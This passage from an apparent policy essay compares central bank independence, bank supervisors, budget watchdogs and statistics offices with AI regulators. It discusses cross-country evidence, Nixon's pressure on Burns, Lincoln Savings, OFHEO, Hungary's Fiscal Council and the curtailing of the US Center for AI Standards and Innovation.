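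Quorums and supermajority votes make it harder for an agency to act. They would help if a president wanted to use an AI regulator against a disfavored company. In a recession, the more likely danger is that the regulator doesn't enforce its rules, and a president who wants that would benefit from a board that cannot meet. A rule that applies without any action by the agency would be more useful. If the statute barred the release of a frontier model until the regulator had published its test results, dismissing the regulator would delay the release. The president would have to find somebody willing to sign the results, or ask Congress to change the law.

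State regulators avoid the problem because *Slaughter* concerns only the federal president. But a governor may have just as much reason to protect local employers, and states where developers have their headquarters would face the most pressure in a slump.

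## What studies across many countries find

Six countries are not enough to show how well legal protection works in general, partly because dramatic cases attract attention. Economists have tried to answer this with data on dozens of countries. To do so, they have to measure how independent each central bank is, and their results depend heavily on which measure they use.

### Scoring laws and counting governors

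Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, graded the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law on 16 criteria, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a law that lets the government dismiss the governor at will scores 0 on dismissal, and one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83. Limits on lending to the government make up 50% of the total score, the rules on the governor 20%, and the bank's objectives and its say over policy 15% each. The Reichsbank of 1922 would have scored well on the rules for its governor, who had a life term, and very badly on lending.

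In the 1980s, West Germany had the highest score for legal central bank independence, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10. The median was 0.33 among industrial countries and 0.34 among developing ones, although inflation was usually much higher in the developing countries. So either the laws had little effect on inflation, or they did not reflect how independent the banks were in practice.

Argentina's central bank law scored 0.40, above the median, and gave the governor a four-year term. But by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 Argentine governors lasted about 13 months on average. The tradition continued after the study period, and by late 2019 the bank had had 61 presidents in 84 years, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Sandleris confirms resignation as Central Bank chief*.

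Cukierman and his colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. They reasoned that a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little chance to resist the government or plan beyond the election. They guessed that independence suffers seriously once a country changes governors more often than about once every four or five years. The table shows some of their figures for the 1980s, with inflation converted to a yearly average.

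| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 38% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |

Across all the countries, the rank correlation between the legal score and how often central bank governors changed was zero. The length of the governor's legal term explained only about 7% of the variation in how often governors actually changed. Industrial countries with higher legal scores had lower inflation. Among developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with high inflation.

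Governor turnover is also a flawed measure of independence. Iceland kept the same governors throughout the 1980s and still had high inflation, perhaps because governments have no reason to replace a governor who never resists them. Another problem is that governments may dismiss governors because inflation is high, as Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, notes in his speech *Central bank independence* (2026). He cites a 2008 paper by Dreher, Sturm and de Haan on whether high inflation causes central bankers to lose their jobs. If it does, turnover is partly a result of the inflation it is supposed to explain.

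Newer indexes of central bank independence mostly improve how the law is measured. The economist Davide Romelli's index tracks changes in legislation over time, and Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, used a survey to decide how much weight to give each legal feature. Neither helps much with a country like Argentina, where the governor left because he was expected to.

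### Where new laws lowered inflation

Because countries such as Germany and Argentina differ in many ways, *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compares each country with itself, before and after a major reform that gave its central bank more legal independence. It covers the years 1972 to 2005 and 52 countries, 40 of which had such a reform.

They expected reform to help most where the limits on a country's leaders were neither strong nor weak, and built a simple model to explain why. A politician cares partly about the public and partly about payments from a lobby that gains from inflation, such as firms that get cheap credit from the central bank. The lobby pays just enough to make inflation worth the politician's while. A reform makes inflation more costly for the politician, for example because he can no longer simply order the bank to lend. With the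 symbols changed to avoid confusion with the earlier model, inflation settles at:

inflation = [g − (wc + r) / (1 − w)] / b, or zero if this is negative

The weight the politician puts on the public, w, stands for how tightly courts, parliament and elections constrain him. The lobby's initial gain from inflation is g, and b is how fast that gain shrinks as inflation rises. The harm to the public is c, and r is the cost the reform adds. The table sets g, c and b to 1 and r to 0.2, so inflation is in arbitrary units.

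| Weight on the public (w) | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making a central bank independent does more to lower inflation when politicians care more about the public, because they are harder to bribe. But once constraints on politicians are strong enough, inflation is already low and the reform has nothing to fix. Inflation in the United Kingdom, for example, was low before the Bank of England became independent. In Zimbabwe, where constraints were weak, a 1995 law gave the central bank its own budget and made inflation its only concern. Robert Mugabe's government still turned to hyperinflation when it ran out of other ways to reward the army and its supporters.

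The data roughly fit. Acemoglu and his colleagues sorted countries by a standard score for legal limits on the executive. Among countries that reformed, inflation fell by about 24 percentage points in the middle group, measured from the sample's average of 58%, but did not change noticeably in the groups with the strongest or weakest limits. The size of the effect should not be taken literally, because at the sample's median inflation rate of 8%, the same estimate implies a fall of 11 points, which would mean falling prices.

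There are other reasons for caution. In some versions of the test, countries with weak limits also improved, and their results could not be reliably distinguished from those of the middle group. The sample leaves out Africa and the former socialist countries. Governments tend to pass these laws as part of a larger program against inflation. Argentina tied the peso to the dollar shortly before its reform of the early 1990s, and in Bolivia, Chile and Greece inflation started falling before the law changed. The paper describes its results as correlations.

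The paper's other finding, at least as important for the design of oversight bodies, is that government spending tended to rise after reform in the middle group, where reform seemed to lower inflation. Acemoglu and his colleagues call this the seesaw effect. If a reform blocks one policy tool without changing the underlying politics, politicians use another. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana of Colombia could buy support by directing the central bank to lend cheaply to favored firms. The bank became independent in 1991, so in the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper, trying to stay in office after it emerged that he had taken money from a drug cartel, raised public employees' wages and military spending instead.

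The evidence for the seesaw is weaker than the evidence on inflation. The seesaw is also not obviously a failure, since Colombia got lower inflation and its spending at least went through the budget, where people could see it. But it is a reason to check what a law still allows, since a minister barred from instructing an AI regulator could still cut its staff.

### How often governments press

Measures of central bank independence based on laws or on governor turnover don't detect a governor who stays in office and does what politicians ask. In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, the economist Carola Binder (2024) tried to observe political pressure directly. She read regular country reports from two business information firms. For each of 118 central banks in every quarter since 2010, she recorded whether a report mentioned political pressure and whether the bank seemed to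 be resisting or giving in.

About 39% of the central banks studied came under reported pressure at least once, and 6% did in an average quarter. The share reached 14% in the first quarter of 2019, the highest in the data. In more than nine cases in ten, governments wanted easier money. The central banks of Turkey, Myanmar, Venezuela, Angola and Argentina gave in most often, and were also among the most frequently pressured. Japan's central bank was often pressured too, but was not among those that gave in most.

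Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* found that legal independence made almost no difference to how often governments pressured central banks. Turkey's law scored around the 90th percentile, yet its central bank faced pressure in 60% of the quarters. Only in poorer countries did stronger laws go with slightly less pressure. Pressure was more common under nationalist governments and less common in countries with more checks and balances. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, which draws on the same kind of reports, also found public pressure far more likely under populists. Its model predicts that a government willing to accept the consequences of a public fight can often win concessions without changing the law.

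Inflation tended to rise after a central bank came under political pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people start to doubt the bank and expect higher prices, which then makes prices rise. This is plausible, but a government that spends heavily may both push up prices and pressure its central bank, in which case the pressure would not be the cause of the inflation.

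Her method also depends on what the report writers could see. Open attacks like Erdoğan's are easy to count, but pressure that a president applies by telephone leaves little trace unless he records his calls.

### Nixon, Burns and the price of pressure

Richard Nixon blamed his narrow defeat in the 1960 presidential election partly on tight monetary policy under Eisenhower, and he was determined not to let it happen again in 1972. In January 1970 he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chairman of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in he joked that he hoped Burns would "independently" come to share his views.

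*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) gathers evidence of President Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns. In July 1971, Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon behaved like an emperor and expected him to "toe the mark." That month, Nixon started a smear campaign claiming that Burns wanted a higher salary. In the autumn, Burns received a stern letter predicting disaster if he did not expand the money supply. He and Nixon were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with an average of about three times a quarter for presidents and Fed officials.

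On 14 February 1972 Nixon told his adviser George Shultz, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some," referring to Fed chair Arthur Burns. Later that day Nixon reminded Burns that monetary policy takes time to work. "I really don't care what you do in April," he said, because only what the Fed did before then could affect the November election.

Burns assured Nixon more than once that the money supply was under control. Interest rates fell before the election, and in the last quarter of 1971 policy was more than 1.5 percentage points easier than the state of the economy would normally have justified. Of the 22 dissenting votes on Burns's committee between his arrival and the election, 20 were for tighter policy. After the election, 12 of 17 were for easier policy.

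No document proves that Burns changed a decision because of Nixon. Hetzel, the historian of the 1951 Accord, accepts that Nixon pressed Burns but argues that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, not on money. If so, Burns was a little like Havenstein and might have eased policy without being asked. The dissents do not show whether Nixon's pressure changed his decisions, because a chairman with mistaken views would also have provoked them.

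Drechsel studied what such pressure does to the economy by going through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016, and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Clinton had 6. Simply comparing the number of contacts with inflation would be misleading, because presidents also call the Fed when the economy is in trouble.

He starts with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. The series are contacts, interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit. He attributes whatever the equations fail to predict to new events, or "shocks." Many combinations of shocks would fit the data equally well, so he keeps only those in which a pressure shock raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and in which that shock explains more of the jump in contacts in late 1971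 than all the other shocks combined. That is the one episode where the tapes and the diary reveal the motive, so he uses it to learn what pressure looks like in the data and then looks for the same pattern in other years.

One study estimates that ten extra contacts between a president and Federal Reserve officials in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. By that estimate, half of Nixon's 34 contacts, spread over six months, would raise prices by about 7%, and all 34 would raise them by about 14%. The price level doubled between 1971 and 1981, so Nixon's pressure could account for only a modest part of that decade's inflation.

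Output did not rise after a pressure shock. After an ordinary rate cut in the same model, GDP was about 2% higher two years later and the increase in prices soon faded. Drechsel thinks expectations explain the difference, since newspapers covered the quarrel between Nixon and Burns. Forecasters' expected inflation eventually rose by about four points after a pressure shock, compared with one point after an ordinary cut of the same size.

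The estimate is uncertain. The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, but makes no such assumption about later years. The ranges exclude zero only at some horizons, and they are 68% ranges, a looser standard than most fields use. Without the condition about 1971, the effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters, so the result depends heavily on one president. Leaving out the years before 1951 also weakens it. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024), estimated the effect of the same half-strength pressure at more than 8%.

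In *Discussion*, her comments on the earlier version, Amy Handlan (2024) pointed out that many other things affected the economy in the 1970s. For instance, Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in August 1971. To test for this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the data on contacts, and prices rose only briefly. Adding a condition based on Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to the original ones. These checks help, but the evidence still comes from a small sample of two presidents.

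Even if the estimate is right, it might not deter a president. Nixon's approval rating was 62% around the election, which he won, and most of the extra inflation came later.

Recent pressure may work differently. Nagel describes a study by the Bundesbank economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau of how markets moved around President Trump's posts about the Fed since 2025. Treasury yields and share prices fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened, but investors did not expect more inflation. Nagel takes this as a sign that investors were worried about American institutions in general. But share prices did not react this way to Cook's dismissal.

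### Does independence cause low inflation?

Adam Posen, then an economist at the New York Fed, argued in 1995 that central bank independence and low inflation have the same cause. Financial firms generally dislike inflation. Where they have political influence, they get both an independent central bank and a government that tolerates high interest rates. If he is right, copying a central bank independence law into a country without such a lobby would achieve little.

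This argument is worrying for anyone designing an AI regulator. AI developers are the best organized interest group in the field and would often gain from a weaker regulator, while no industry of comparable size gains directly from a strict one.

Comparing each country with itself, as Acemoglu and his colleagues did, answers part of the objection. Bankers' influence cannot explain why inflation fell after a particular reform if that influence has always been the same. But the comparison does not help if opinion changed just before the reform, which is likely after a bad bout of inflation. Other economists have used statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect. One of the studies Nagel cites found that in advanced economies reforms came before falls in inflation, not after them. Nagel concludes that the effect often shrinks after such corrections but does not disappear.

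Nagel is hardly neutral, since he runs an independent central bank, but he also lists contrary evidence. A 2010 study by Klomp and de Haan found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. One later study found the link only in developing economies, and another found it only in advanced ones. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports that two economists repeated the 1992 tests with a newer measure and found the relationship "puzzlingly weak or non-existent."

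The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, favors markets over regulation. Its paper *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence does little to predict inflation, and that what matters is how much priority a society gives to stable prices. Its main example is Japan, which kept inflation low even though its central bank had some of the weakest legal independence in the world. The paper argues that economists should stop measuring independence and governments should focus on transparency and accountability.

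The criticism of legal indexes is largely fair, and Cukierman and his colleagues had already conceded much of it. But Mercatus also argues that the Bank of Japan was far more independent in practice than its law implied. If so, Japan supports the view that actual independence keeps inflation low. Accountability also doesn't have to replace independence, since the Bank of England, with its open letters, has both.

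Even where the legal indexes do predict inflation, the governor's protection may not be the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* attributes most of the result in one group of studies to whether the bank could finance the government directly. That is consistent with Germany in 1923, where a ceiling on lending did more to curb inflation than the governor's life term had.

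## Bank supervisors, budget watchdogs and statistics offices

A ceiling on lending to the government works partly because anyone can check whether the central bank has kept to it. Most of the bank's other work is nearly as easy to check, because it sets one interest rate for everybody and a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. An AI regulator, by contrast, would rule on named companies. Each ruling would have an obvious loser with money for lawyers, and a bad ruling might go unnoticed until an accident years later.

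For decades, bank supervisors have decided, mostly in private, whether particular banks are safe, and they may learn that they were wrong only when a bank fails. Budget watchdogs and statistics offices are more like AI safety institutes, which also publish findings but can't make anyone act on them.

### The case for and against insulating regulators

Kohn holds that regulation is more political than monetary policy because it affects firms unevenly. He therefore accepts, up to a point, that a new US administration now tends to get its own choice of Fed vice chair for supervision. But he wants regulators to have some protection from political pressure. Looser bank rules soon increase lending, while the added risk of a crisis builds up over years. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model early earns money and hires people this year, while any harm may come under a later government.

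In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed tests for handing power to unelected officials. Among other things, the legislature should hand over power only if it can state the goal clearly, the public broadly agrees with the goal, politicians have trouble keeping their promises about it, and the officials would not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses.

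AI regulation passes one test for delegating a task to an independent body, which is whether governments would be tempted to break their own promises about it, as they are when they promise not to protect houses built on a flood plain. It does badly on another test, the clarity of the goal. The Bank of England can aim at 2% inflation, but there is no agreed number for how safe AI should be. *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) cites Tucker on the same problem in banking, where the lack of a measurable goal makes it harder to hold unelected regulators to account.

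Whether an AI regulator would have to choose winners and losers depends on the task. Checking that a developer ran a safety test properly is mostly a technical matter. The accountability argument from *Trump v. Slaughter* is strongest for decisions that are not mainly technical, such as how much risk of a disaster the country should accept in exchange for cheaper medicines.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Fraccaroli and his colleagues concede that independence from ministers doesn't stop a bank from offering a supervisor a bribe or a job, though they find little evidence on job offers. Rimšēvičs had strong legal protection when, according to two Latvian courts, he took a bribe. A separate study of 116 countries by Fraccaroli, reported in Central Banking's *Shared supervision can help avoid 'capture'*, suggests that dividing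 supervision among several agencies may make capture harder.

Companies lobby ministers and legislators as well as regulators. If a regulator depends on politicians for its orders and its money, a company that can't persuade the regulator can lobby the politicians instead. Taking away a regulator's independence may therefore give industry another way to influence it.

A US executive order of February 2025 put the Fed's regulation of banks under presidential oversight but exempted its interest rate decisions. Tarullo (2025), a former Fed governor, calls this split unworkable because the same governors do both jobs. A president enforces such an order by threatening to dismiss them, which also threatens the Fed's freedom to set interest rates. *Trump v. Cook* has probably weakened that threat. Even so, Kevin Warsh said at his confirmation hearing that the Fed's independence does not extend to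 bank regulation, and a post on the law blog Notice & Comment argues that the Fed has already ceded much of its independence there to the Treasury. An AI law could create the problem Tarullo describes if it protected officials' independence in one job, such as testing models, but not in another, such as deciding whether to ban them.

### Bad loans after reform

Quintyn and Taylor (2002), in *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability*, argued that bank supervisors need independence for the same reasons as central banks. Fraccaroli and colleagues tested the idea on more than 3,000 banks in some 40 countries between 1999 and 2019. They scored each country's law on who appoints and removes the head of the supervisory agency, how long the head serves, whether the agency can issue binding rules without government approval, and whether the government controls its budget. They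 then looked at what happened to banks after a reform raised a country's score.

In the year after a reform, the share of a bank's loans that were bad was about 2.8 percentage points lower than the model would otherwise predict. At a bank where 8% of loans were bad, that would reduce the share to about 5%. The estimate ranged from 1.7 to 2.9 points depending on which other factors the model included, and the result held without the United States, Greece and Indonesia. Banks also took less risk and became more efficient, and their profits did not fall.

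The speed of the improvement is a little suspicious. New loans often take longer than a year to go bad, so more careful lending probably explains little of it. Independent supervisors may have pushed banks to write off old bad loans, one of the routes the paper suggests. Some banks may instead have been recovering anyway, since many of the reforms came in 2011, after the global financial crisis. The study controls for economic growth and worldwide trends, but those controls may not capture every country's recovery. Two of its three authors work for the Bank of England, which itself supervises banks.

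Banks lent less after the reforms. Davies (2020), the first chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, points out that the effect was not dramatic and that some of the missing loans might have gone to companies that were not viable. Ministers would probably worry more about reduced lending in a recession.

A good score for legal independence can be misleading. Turkey's banking agency had strong legal protection, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought its contacts with the government left room for political influence. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, answers to the finance ministry, and in 2016 the IMF found no evidence that the ministry had influenced its supervision. Four years later the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, and the EU's securities regulator pointed to "a heightened risk of influence" by the ministry, Davies reports.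 Perhaps the IMF had found no evidence because no case had yet tested the arrangement.

Fraccaroli and his colleagues also cite research showing that governments tended to loosen financial regulation after making their central banks independent, which fits the seesaw effect.

### Lincoln Savings

American savings and loan associations took in deposits and lent the money out as long, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and hundreds became insolvent. Closing them all would have cost the federal deposit insurance fund far more money than it held. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, let them hold less of their own money against losses and use accounting that made them look healthier. This forbearance kept insolvent firms open, and their owners, with little left to lose, had good reason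 to gamble with insured deposits. The crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Lincoln Savings, a California association owned by the property developer Charles Keating, took more risks than most associations. In 1985 the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, limited how much associations could put into risky direct investments, and Lincoln far exceeded the limit. In April 1987 four US senators met Gray to ask about the case. A week later five senators met the San Francisco examiners investigating Lincoln. Keating had given or raised about $1.3 million for the five senators' campaigns and causes.

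The examiners recommended that the government take over Lincoln. Gray's term ended that June, and his successor, Danny Wall, moved the case from San Francisco to Washington. The government did not seize Lincoln until April 1989, and the failure cost taxpayers around $3 billion. More than 20,000 people, many of them elderly, had bought bonds in its parent company, often at Lincoln's own branches, and the bonds lost most of their value.

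The senators said they were helping a constituent whom the regulator had treated unfairly. The Senate's ethics committee reprimanded only one of them, Alan Cranston. It is hard to say how much the meetings mattered, because Wall was the one who delayed the case. Gray served his full fixed term, so protection from dismissal would not have helped. Congress abolished the Bank Board in August 1989.

### Fannie Mae and its overseer

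The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised only two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed home loans. In 2006 their debts and guarantees came to $4.3 trillion, more than the US government owed the public. The companies paid OFHEO's costs, but Congress had to approve the amount every year.

OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts in 2004 when the company's managers sent their lobbyists to Congress. According to OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006), the managers wanted a spending bill that would cut the agency's money until its director was replaced, and an official investigation of OFHEO. CFO's *Fannie Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) reports that staff of the senator who chaired the subcommittee that controlled OFHEO's budget worked with the lobbyists, and that he sent a letter they had apparently drafted. OFHEO still finished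 its investigation, found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion, and announced a $400 million penalty in May 2006.

In *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010), given to the commission that investigated the financial crisis, OFHEO's last director said he thought the yearly vote had held back the agency's early growth and may have contributed to the accounting scandals. Money was less of a problem in his time, though yearly freezes kept the agency short of staff. In early 2007, months before the mortgage market seized up, its budget was frozen at $60 million and it faced a possible shortfall of $7.5 million, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO faces possible budget shortfall*.

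By then OFHEO had capped the amount of mortgages and securities the two companies could own and required them to hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum. In July and August 2007, as other lenders withdrew, the companies pressed OFHEO to lift both restrictions, with support from members of Congress. Lockhart refused. But the FCIC's *Final Report* on the crisis records that OFHEO later loosened the restrictions while both companies were losing billions of dollars.

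There was a case for loosening the rules on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson thought the housing market could not recover unless the two companies kept funding mortgages, and a stricter regulator might have made the slump worse. An AI regulator could face the same choice in a recession if the government and much of the economy had come to rely on a few developers.

The law was also out of date. A 1992 act let the companies hold as little as 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages they guaranteed. A month before they collapsed, both still met the act's requirements, though at market values Freddie Mac's capital was negative. Congress gave the regulator stronger powers and its own budget on 30 July 2008, and 38 days later the government took control of both companies. Writing a requirement into a statute makes it harder for a frightened regulator to relax,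 but also harder to raise. That is a bigger problem for AI, which changes much faster than mortgages do.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary created its Fiscal Council in November 2008, during a rescue by the IMF and the EU that followed years of large deficits and optimistic official forecasts. The council's chairman, George Kopits, described its history in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2011).

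The law protected the council well. Its three members had nine-year terms, longer than two parliaments, and could not have held political office or been active in a party in the previous four years. Parliament elected them unanimously. Public bodies had two weeks to hand over any data the council asked for. Its staff of economists published estimates of what proposed laws would cost. Over three days they checked about 300 amendments to the 2010 budget and found that most of them broke the rule against adding to the deficit. The council could not block anything, though, and its money came from a yearly vote in parliament.

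Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the parliamentary seats in 2010. That November the Fiscal Council complained that the draft 2011 budget did not show how the government had derived its main figures from its economic assumptions, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). Kopits adds that the council thought the government's longer-term forecasts grossly overestimated the benefits of a new flat income tax.

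A Fidesz member of parliament proposed cutting the funding of Hungary's fiscal council to a tiny fraction of what it had requested. The government then had parliament close the council's staff office, replace its members and limit it to a general opinion on the yearly budget, officially to save money. The new council had an unpaid, part-time chairman and two other members, the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. A Fidesz member of parliament had just taken over the audit office. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis wrote on his blog that the government had "effectively abolished" the council (Mainly Macro's *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012)).

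The delay that Rogoff expects from repeal did not protect the council, because the government controlled parliament and nobody with much influence gained enough from the council's work to stall the change. Protests in the press and a bad reaction from investors did not stop it either. No treaty covered the council, but when the same government tried to remove the governor of the central bank, it failed because the European Central Bank objected that this would break an EU treaty.

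The rebuilt council later gained a veto over the budget, which the old one never had, and the president may dissolve a parliament that has not passed a budget by 31 March, as The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* explains. Because the council members' terms don't match parliament's, one party's appointees could help bring down the next party's government. Long terms protect whoever holds the seats, so combining them with a veto is risky.

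Kopits thinks budget watchdogs are most vulnerable in their first years, before they have criticized governments of different parties. The US Congressional Budget Office built its reputation in the 1970s by criticizing administrations of both parties. Venezuela's budget office, modeled on it, lasted three years before President Hugo Chávez ended it in 2000. Today's AI safety institutes are about as young as these two offices were then.

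### The labor statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed the numbers were rigged. Commissioners usually serve for four years, but a president can dismiss them at any time, according to PBS's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, a career official, became acting head.

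The dismissal does not seem to have changed the figures. Under Wiatrowski, the bureau reported job losses in several months. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that no evidence of manipulation has emerged.

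The commissioner is the only political appointee at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Career staff compile the figures by published methods and release them on dates announced in advance. A new commissioner who wanted to make the figures look better would therefore need many people's help, and outsiders would notice a late report.

Shortages of money and staff did more damage. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau reduced the sample behind the consumer price index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect data during a 43-day government shutdown, so the country has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap. Many experienced people have left, and Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that replacing their expertise will take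 time. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that statisticians will be among them.

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and two other economists, 2026) estimates that the loss of trust after the dismissal reduced output by about $20 billion, compared with the bureau's yearly budget of $704 million. The economists used an index based on the share of newspaper articles that discuss uncertainty about economic policy, which averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after. They subtracted a little from this rise for the large job revisions, which would have raised the index anyway. Of 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty in the second week, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so they attributed that share of the remaining rise,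 22 points, to the dismissal. They then used earlier research on uncertainty to estimate the lost output.

The estimate is very rough, since another of their methods attributes 83 points to the dismissal, almost four times as much. The index also rises when newspapers write about a quarrel, whether or not any company changes its plans. Still, many companies rely on the bureau's figures, which gives them a reason to object when a president attacks it. Few companies would miss an AI safety institute's reports in the same way, and the developers might be glad to see them stop.

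### Which AI body resembles which

The European AI Office most resembles a bank supervisor. It rules on named companies and belongs to the European Commission, somewhat as BaFin answers to a ministry. OFHEO is a better guide than BaFin to how a recession might affect the AI Office, because only a few companies build frontier models and governments want them to keep investing. An American AI regulator would resemble OFHEO even more closely if Congress voted on its budget every year. A levy on developers would not by itself end Congress's control over that budget, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for OFHEO and Congress still decided how much it could spend.

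The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are more like the bodies that only publish. Hungary's Fiscal Council is the more worrying comparison, because a government could close or shrink either AI body and justify it as a way to save money. Both started with less protection than the council, whose members had nine-year terms and a legal right to data.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has held up better, but the institutes lack much of what helped it. They have no monthly figure due on a known date, so a government can hold back a report without leaving an obvious gap, and the US center has already stopped publishing its tests. They also depend on a few developers for access to models. Losing any one employer from its surveys does the bureau little harm, but an institute that lost access to one leading developer's models could no longer test some of the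 most capable models in the world.

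## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the bills that would change it

No law established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so in 2026 the Trump administration could change its leaders, stop its publications and draw it closer to the White House without asking Congress. Hungary's government, by contrast, had to pass a law to cut back its Fiscal Council. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Congress funds the center each year but has left nearly everything else to the Commerce Department.

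### Three leaders in four months

The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, and it wrote guidelines for testing. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on helping American companies compete.

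In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the center, and the White House removed him four days later. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The administration presumably knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, though it is fair to argue that a recent employee of one developer shouldn't judge its rivals.

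Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. In early November he still held both jobs, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, also left in the summer.

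Even if the official's account of Fall's departure is true, a director who is only filling in, or who also has a whole agency to run, is badly placed to resist the government. The short-lived central bank governors whom Cukierman and his colleagues counted were in a similar position.

### Testing without publishing

The center used to publish some of its results. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published a test of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

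On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center because of national security concerns. The administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments that month.

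Some secrecy is reasonable for security. A report that a new model can break into a particular kind of software could help attackers until somebody fixes it. Security is a much weaker reason for withholding tests of Chinese models that anyone can already download, and it does not explain why the department removed the list of testing agreements.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar point in a letter to the White House's cyber director and its science adviser on 26 June (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's involvement but thought the center's public comparisons had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published." Other members of Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, but the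 center was still not publishing in November.

Two people told Transformer that testing continued throughout. Career staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise kept working after Trump dismissed the commissioner. But the bureau still publishes its figures every month, while outsiders can no longer tell whether the center's tests are any good or whether anyone has softened the results.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News, so at least one large developer did not want it to disappear. This is more encouraging than what happened at Fannie Mae, whose managers lobbied to cut their overseer's budget. But a developer might value a competent government tester that can find faults before a release and still not want the public to read the results.

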